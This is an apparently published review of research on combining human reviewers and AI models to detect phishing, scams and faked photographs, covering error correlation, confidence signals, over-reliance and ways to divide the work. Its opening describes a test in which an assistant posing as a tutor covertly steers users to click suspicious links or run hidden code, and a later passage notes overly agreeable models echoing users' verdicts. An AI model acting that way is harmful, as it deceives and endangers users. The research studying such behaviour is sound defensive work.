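One task, Hidden Agenda, was close to fraud detection. An assistant posing as a tutor tries to get the user to click a suspicious link, find someone's email address or run hidden code. Participants read 60 of these conversations and judged 83.3% correctly, compared with 81.7% for the model. According to Xu and colleagues, people were better at noticing social manipulation and the model at noticing technical threats, and their errors overlapped less than on most other tasks. This is the most encouraging evidence for pairing people and models against fraud. But another AI had written most of each innocent conversation, so reviewers may have picked up on a change of style. Participants could also consult AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them entirely, which may have made their errors more like the model's.

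### A test on faked photographs

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, studied a different kind of deception, faked photographs of the sort people submit in consumer and insurance disputes. They collected 200 real photographs of subjects such as cracked screens, spoiled food and receipts, and had six image generators imitate each one. 136 people judged 20 images each, and four AI models that can read images judged all 1,400 images, real and generated.

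Tan and colleagues measured the correlation between each pair of reviewers' correct and incorrect answers across 999 images. It was 0.66 to 0.84 between models but only 0.26 to 0.34 between models and people. All four models missed the same fake 38.8% of the time, compared with the 9.9% expected if their errors were independent. The researchers conclude that adding more models can't replace a person.

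These correlations can't go straight into the formulas above, because they mix real and fake images. No model called a real photograph fake. If about a fifth of the 999 images were real, being right about all of them would alone make two models correlate at about 0.2, even if the fakes they missed were unrelated. The low correlation with people is also partly noise, because each fake had fewer than two human verdicts on average, and one person's guess is a poor measure of how hard an image is for people. Tan and colleagues don't report the correlation between one person's verdicts and another's, which would have shown how much the noise matters.

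The choice of generator explains much of the rest.

| Image generator | Fakes caught by people | Fakes caught by the models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |

If the models' errors were independent within each generator's images, about 29% of the fakes would still get past all four. So about two thirds of the excess over 9.9% comes from some generators being hard for every model. People found nearly the same generators hard. Fraud could well follow this pattern, with most people and most models missing the same few kinds of message, such as a plausible request to change bank details.

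On 18.8% of images, people were right and most models were wrong, and on another 15.2% both groups were wrong. People therefore caught about 55% of the fakes that most models missed. Some of that came from a lower threshold for calling an image fake. People also called 36% of real photographs fake, and someone who flagged 36% of images at random would catch 36% of the models' misses. The gap between 36% and 55% suggests that people noticed something the models missed. For example, one synthetic photograph showed burnt toast served with fresh diced tomatoes. All four models confidently classified it as real, but a participant objected that nobody would plate burnt food like that.

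*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both answered an ordinary question wrongly, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models were more alike in their errors. These agreement rates don't carry over to a yes-or-no fraud task, where two wrong reviewers always agree. But the greater similarity among more accurate models is still a reason to doubt that a second model from the latest generation would be an independent check on the first. A person's errors probably resemble a model's less than a second model's would, but the evidence doesn't show that they are independent.

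### Signs of which reviewer is right

A model may judge an email legitimate when an analyst thinks it is phishing. Trusting the more confident reviewer works only if each reviewer is usually more confident when right than when wrong.

People's confidence is a weak sign of whether they are right, so an office could use it as a hint but not rely on it. The Nebulon participants rated their confidence at 80.1 out of 100 on average when they were right and 70.3 when they were wrong, with standard deviations of 22 and 24. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, their AUC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones was about 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

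Jain and colleagues found that people's average confidence stayed between 60% and 80% while the classifiers' varied much more, and they suggest that human confidence is better calibrated. Steady confidence of about 70% matches an accuracy of about 70%, but it can't show which verdicts are wrong. A classifier whose confidence varies widely could be more useful, as long as it is more confident when it is more accurate.

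For models, confidence seems to be the weakest sign of accuracy in judging deception, where fraud screening would need it most. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring GPT-5-mini's confidence. On a mixed set of difficult questions, the best had an AUC of 0.81 for telling correct answers from wrong ones. On the three deception tasks, every method was close to 0.50, no better than chance. Recalibrating can't fix this, because it doesn't change how answers rank by confidence. Choosing between people and the model by confidence raised overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The older model in *SecureNet* had a similar problem with phishing. It gave suspicion scores of 8 or 9 to legitimate messages it wrongly flagged, and 0 to phishing it missed.

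In the photograph study, the models were less accurate when they were more confident. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at a confidence of 5 out of 7 but only 29% of the time at 7. People's accuracy rose with confidence, from about 30% at 2 to 82% at 7. But the models' result depends heavily on the mix of images. Six out of seven images were fake, and the models often called fakes real with high confidence. If most of the photographs were genuine, the same confident "real" verdicts would nearly all be right.

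A model's verdict can be a better sign of whether it is right than its confidence is. One model in this study was always right when it called an image fake, so a person needed to check only its "real" verdicts, which were less reliable. Because fraud is rare, a similar rule might work for email only if the model almost never flagged legitimate mail.

The kind of message could also help decide how much weight to give each reviewer's verdict. When Steyvers and colleagues combined human and machine verdicts on photographs, accounting for the categories each reviewer tended to confuse improved accuracy about as much as using people's confidence ratings did. Using the machine's confidence improved it more than twice as much as either. For fraud, the Hidden Agenda results suggest that an office might trust people more on social manipulation and the model more on technical details. It would first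 have to measure the accuracy of both on enough messages of each kind.

None of these signs helps when both reviewers make the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to settle. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong answer to difficult science questions, both with high confidence. The test had only 46 questions, but Gorbett and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. In their worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

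Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to find some of these shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give each model a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. An office could similarly ask a model separately whether an email is fraudulent and whether it is legitimate. This would miss a model that consistently calls a fraud legitimate. To find those errors, someone has to investigate a sample of the messages that both reviewers let through.

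## What happens when people and models screen together

Combining people and models can fail even if they make different errors. The rule for settling disagreements may lead to the wrong verdict, or one reviewer may become less careful because of the other. Both risks depend on how an office divides the work.

### Four ways to divide the work

In the cheapest arrangement, the model screens everything and people review only what it flags. Reviewers can clear the model's false alarms, but they never see the fraud it missed, so their review can lower the hit rate but cannot raise it. If the model catches 90% of the fraud and reviewers confirm 90% of its correct flags, together they catch 81% of the fraud.

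A person can instead decide on every message after seeing the model's verdict. To improve on the model's accuracy, the person must overturn more wrong verdicts than right ones, which gets harder as models improve. Suppose a model judges 95 of 100 messages correctly. A person who overturns all five wrong verdicts, but also 6% of the right ones, ends up with slightly more errors than the model made alone.

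A person and a model can also judge separately and send their disagreements to a third reviewer. This can correct any error that only one of them makes, provided the third reviewer is good at contested messages. Suppose the person has the Nebulon participants' hit and false-alarm rates, the model has a d′ of 2.5, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. If the third reviewer judges contested messages as well as the participants judged ordinary ones, the d′ of the whole arrangement is about 2.75. If the third reviewer can only guess on contested messages, it is about 2.2, worse than the model alone. This arrangement also takes a lot of reviewers' time, because one person reads every message and another reads about 13% of the legitimate mail again.

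Under deferral, the model classifies the messages on which its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person. This can correct the model's low-confidence errors, but not its high-confidence ones. Suppose a model makes 40 errors on 1,000 messages and defers the 100 with the lowest confidence to a person, who misjudges 18 of them. If 25 of the model's errors were among the deferred messages, total errors fall from 40 to 33. If the model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, only about four of its errors will be among them, and total errors rise to 54. Deferral therefore reduces errors only if the model would have misjudged more of the deferred messages than the person does. That may not hold, since Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance on deception tasks.

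### Six emails and a chatbot

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* is the most direct test of people taking a language model's advice about phishing. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recruited 34 people, 22 of whom had PhDs. Each participant judged six emails, three of them phishing. They judged three alone and three while chatting with an assistant built on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. The researchers randomized whether participants worked alone or with the assistant first.

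The false-alarm rates in the table assume that half the emails in each condition were phishing.

| Reviewer | Precision | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.60 | 1.00 | about 67% |
| People alone | 0.73 | 0.91 | about 34% |
| People with the model | 0.77 | 0.94 | about 29% |

With the assistant, people's d′ was about 2.1, compared with 1.8 without it, and their threshold for flagging a message hardly changed. People and the model together also made fewer errors than the model alone, which flagged most of the legitimate mail, so the two appear to complement each other.

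The gain in precision is small, though. The published figures are consistent with people alone being correct on 93 of the 102 messages they labelled phishing, and people with the assistant being correct on 49 of 52. The researchers call the improvement significant, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

The changes people made after asking for advice are better evidence, because in each case the same person judged the same email twice. Participants switched from a wrong verdict to the assistant's correct one in 14 cases, and from a correct verdict to the assistant's wrong one in three. If the advice had been as likely to harm as to help, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. In another eight cases, participants kept a wrong verdict despite correct advice, so under-reliance led to more errors than over-reliance did.

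People were more likely to follow the assistant's advice when it gave a definite classification (β = 1.57, p = 0.026). In a logistic regression, that coefficient multiplies the odds of following the advice by about 4.8. About half of the assistant's 138 replies were definite, such as calling the email phishing, while others said only that it might be. One non-expert participant admitted that the AI had changed their mind "easily".

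The person can also influence the model. In pilot studies, the researchers found that overly agreeable models biased people's decisions, so they told the assistant not to adopt a user's theory too early. Some participants still included their own verdict in the question, for instance by saying they thought the email was phishing. If the model echoes that verdict, the person becomes more confident without having any new evidence.

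The study used only six emails, so it can show how people respond to advice but not how accurate people, the model or the pair would be on other mail. The model's false-alarm rate of 67% probably means it flagged two of the three legitimate emails, a result compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. The model was also weaker than its users, whereas an office today could choose one stronger than most of its staff.

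### Analysts with a stronger partner

Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing agent tested professional analysts with a better assistant. 52 analysts worked alone, and another 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email with a short explanation. Microsoft told the second group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

The agent had made no errors on the trial's emails, so the researchers had to invent some. To create a miss, they took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to "not malicious" and replaced its explanation with the one for a similar harmless email. For example, they gave a fake Microsoft 365 notice the explanation for a genuine one. Each analyst's queue of 25 emails contained one invented miss and one invented false alarm.

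Analysts who saw the agent's wrong "not malicious" verdict missed the malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working alone (p = 0.001). Because the analysts were randomly assigned to see the advice or not, this is strong evidence of over-reliance. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, 54% of the advised analysts and 48% of the others flagged it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The analysts seem to have checked the agent's verdict when it called an email malicious but accepted it when it called one harmless.

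The advice helped on harmless emails that the agent had cleared. Advised analysts also cleared 86% of these, compared with 65% for analysts working alone. The next table combines the published rates for each kind of email to compare four ways of handling the same queue, so its figures for analysts alone differ slightly from the trial's overall averages.

| Arrangement | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
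|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 82% | 36% | 1.29 | −0.28 |
| Analysts decide with the agent's advice | 81% | 16% | 1.88 | +0.05 |
| Agent alone | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | +0.40 |
| Agent filters, analysts review its flags | 70% | 2.7% | 2.46 | +0.70 |

The agent's advice made the analysts considerably more accurate, but they remained less accurate than the agent. In an average queue, they overturned one of its two wrong verdicts and about three of its 23 correct ones. They relied on its advice too much when it missed an attack and too little in many other cases.

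When analysts reviewed only the emails the agent had flagged, d′ stayed almost the same and the threshold rose. The agent could have achieved nearly the same result alone by flagging fewer emails. Even when all its flags were correct, the analysts confirmed only 88% of the malicious emails. The trial rewarded speed, so analysts with more time might do better.

The experiment may overstate how useful people would be in practice, because the researchers invented the agent's misses. They attached wrong verdicts to malicious emails that unaided analysts usually caught. An email that the agent actually misses would probably fool more analysts.

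Microsoft's agent uses the filtering arrangement, closing employees' reports that it classifies as harmless so that analysts never spend time on them. By the company's own figures, this filtering and the agent's advice together let analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute when the agent makes no errors, and 3.1 times as many under the trial's more pessimistic assumptions. About four fifths of the gain comes from the filtering.

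Bono concludes that showing analysts the mail the agent has closed has little benefit, because they mostly agree with the agent. Judging by the figures, the trade-off is less clear-cut. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 119 of them malicious, and the agent catches 80% of those, as in Microsoft's internal tests. It would close about 24 malicious reports without anyone looking. At the trial's rates, advised analysts who read everything it had closed would find about 13 of these, but they would also read more than 850 harmless emails and wrongly flag about 120. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the 13 attacks would cost. A company could also have analysts check a random sample of closed reports, which would at least let it estimate how many attacks the agent was missing.

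### The wider record on people and AI

Experiments in other fields show the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

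The result depended strongly on which partner was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. When the same researchers used the same set-up for identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%.

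Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That would explain why, in the phishing studies, CSIRO's participants were more accurate than Llama 2 and gained from its advice, while Microsoft's analysts were less accurate than the agent and made its verdicts worse. But the two studies differed in many other ways, so their results fit this explanation without confirming it.

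In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the earlier review to cover experiments with generative AI, which includes language models. They used AI agents to find papers and extract the results. By October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in that review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

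The comparison with the better partner uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments didn't measure how the AI performed alone. Many studies that recommend working with AI therefore can't show whether the person contributed anything. The update is also limited because AI agents may have misread some papers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI model checked more. It would take many misreadings in the same direction to produce such a similar result by accident, but the agents could share a systematic error.

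The experiments behind these averages differed widely. In the 2024 review, more than 95% of the combinations had a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the finding applies mainly to advice and much less to independent verdicts or deferral. In the update, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task (p = 0.031 for the comparison with the better partner). This analysis was exploratory, and other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

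Dividing the task makes sense for fraud because an employee who phones a supplier about new bank details gathers evidence the model lacks, rather than just giving a second opinion on the same message. Participants in the CSIRO study noticed that the assistant lacked such information. One wanted to ask it whether the sender worked at their organisation, and another suggested that it also ask users questions.

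In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who reviewed court cases one requirement at a time with an AI's recommendations generally did better than both unassisted people and the AI alone. They adopted some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from good advice than they lost from bad advice. A reviewer may be able to check a recommendation on one requirement, unlike a single verdict on a whole email.

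*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises two experiments on how AI advice can worsen people's judgement. Radiologists were right about 80% of the time, but only 20% to 45% of the time when given an incorrect suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. More experienced radiologists were also misled, though less. Recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters who knew they had a poorer one. Replacing a mediocre fraud model with a better one could therefore make staff less careful, although the better model's accuracy might more than make up for this.

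Teaching people to distrust models isn't a general solution. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which 865 people used tools that detect phishing websites. Those who relied on the tools more were better at avoiding those sites. How much people should rely on a tool depends on how accurate it is on the case in question, which they often can't tell.

### Warnings during a call or chat

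In spoken scams and long chats, the potential victim has to decide what to do while the scammer is still talking, so an analyst has no time to review the model's verdict. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested warnings for this situation with 90 people in South Korea. Everyone heard the same simulated call, in which a fraudster posed as a prosecutor's investigator and asked about bank accounts. Participants were told that the call could be a scam or a genuine official call.

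One group received no warning. A second group saw a single warning at stage 4 of the five-stage call, when the caller asked for financial information. Throughout the call, the third group saw a language model's prediction of the caller's next words, together with a scam warning and the police logo, and heard an alert tone. After each stage, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely the caller was to be a scammer.

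| Stage of the call | No warning | Single warning | Repeated predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fake case introduced | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| 2. Listener implicated | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| 3. Recorded interview set up | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| 4. Financial information requested | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| 5. Summons announced | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The three groups differed significantly at stage 4 (p = 0.039) and stage 5 (p = 0.024). Kim and colleagues conclude that the predictions sustained suspicion better than a single warning, but their figures don't support this well. At stage 5, the group given predictions scored only 0.10 points above the group given a single warning, while both scored more than a point above the group given no warning.

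The researchers found no significant effect of the single warning, but their test used average suspicion over the whole call, including the three stages before anyone saw the warning. Comparing only the published stage 5 averages gives a p-value of about 0.02. This is one of several possible comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated, but it suggests that a well-timed warning also works.

No participant heard a genuine call, so the experiment can't distinguish better judgement from a lower threshold for suspecting fraud. The researchers also selected only accurate predictions, so they didn't test how people respond when the model is wrong.

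Those mistakes could be common. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues gave models transcripts that were half scams and half genuine police calls. GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 20% of the genuine calls, Gemini 2.0 Flash about 58% and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 66% (calculated from the published results). A smaller Korean model flagged only about 2% after the researchers fine-tuned it on the same kinds of calls. The commercial models are old, and the fine-tuned one might do worse on other calls. Still, a false warning with a police logo could lead someone to hang up on a real investigator.

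Tan, See and Kok (2025), in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, tested a similar idea on both scams and harmless conversations. Participants judged eight messaging scenarios, four of them scams. Some participants also saw a scam score and an AI's prediction of what a scammer would say next. A real reply that resembled the prediction was a reason for suspicion.

People caught 88.2% of scams without the AI and 97.0% with it. Judging from the published figures, false alarms also fell, from about 9% to 7%, so d′ rose from about 2.5 to 3.4. This is better evidence than the phone experiment because people also became better at recognising harmless chats. But the comparison is with people alone, so it does not show that the person added anything to the AI.

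Most of the gain came from one job scam. Only 64% of people recognised it without help, and the AI raised this by 23 to 31 percentage points. People already recognised the other three scams at least 94% of the time. Participants under 25 were worse at spotting the job scam than those aged 25 to 44, and were also less likely to call the AI's messages helpful. Tan, See and Kok suspect overconfidence, but a single scenario is weak evidence for a claim about young people.

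A system that monitors everyone's chats also needs a very low false-alarm rate. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a detector that caught 126 of 128 scam conversations. It flagged 2.7% of ordinary conversations and 6.6% of harmless ones written to resemble scams, such as a recruiter's first message. If one conversation in 1,000 were a scam, users would see about 27 false warnings for each scam caught, and might start ignoring the warnings.

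In this test, the detector also benefited more from new evidence than from a second reading of the same words. One part judges single messages and another judges the whole conversation. The conversation part caught all 32 of the scams that the single-message part caught, so adding the single-message part caught no additional scams. A third part checks details such as links and phone numbers. Without it, the system caught just as many scams but flagged 6.7% of ordinary conversations.

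### A trial that counted later cancers

Breast cancer screening shows how to gather stronger evidence, because cancers are rare, readers miss some, and researchers can find many of the missed ones later. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent higher-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, and also advised the radiologists. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, with no significant rise in false positives and 44.2% less reading. The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.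 Gommers and colleagues published those results in January 2026. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support, though the difference was not statistically significant. Sensitivity (the hit rate) was 6.7 percentage points higher, and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) was 98.5%. The trial had no group with software alone, so it could not test whether the combination did better than the software or the radiologists could alone. A comparable fraud trial would randomly assign mailboxes to a model alone, people alone or both together, and then trace later losses back to messages that every reviewer had passed.
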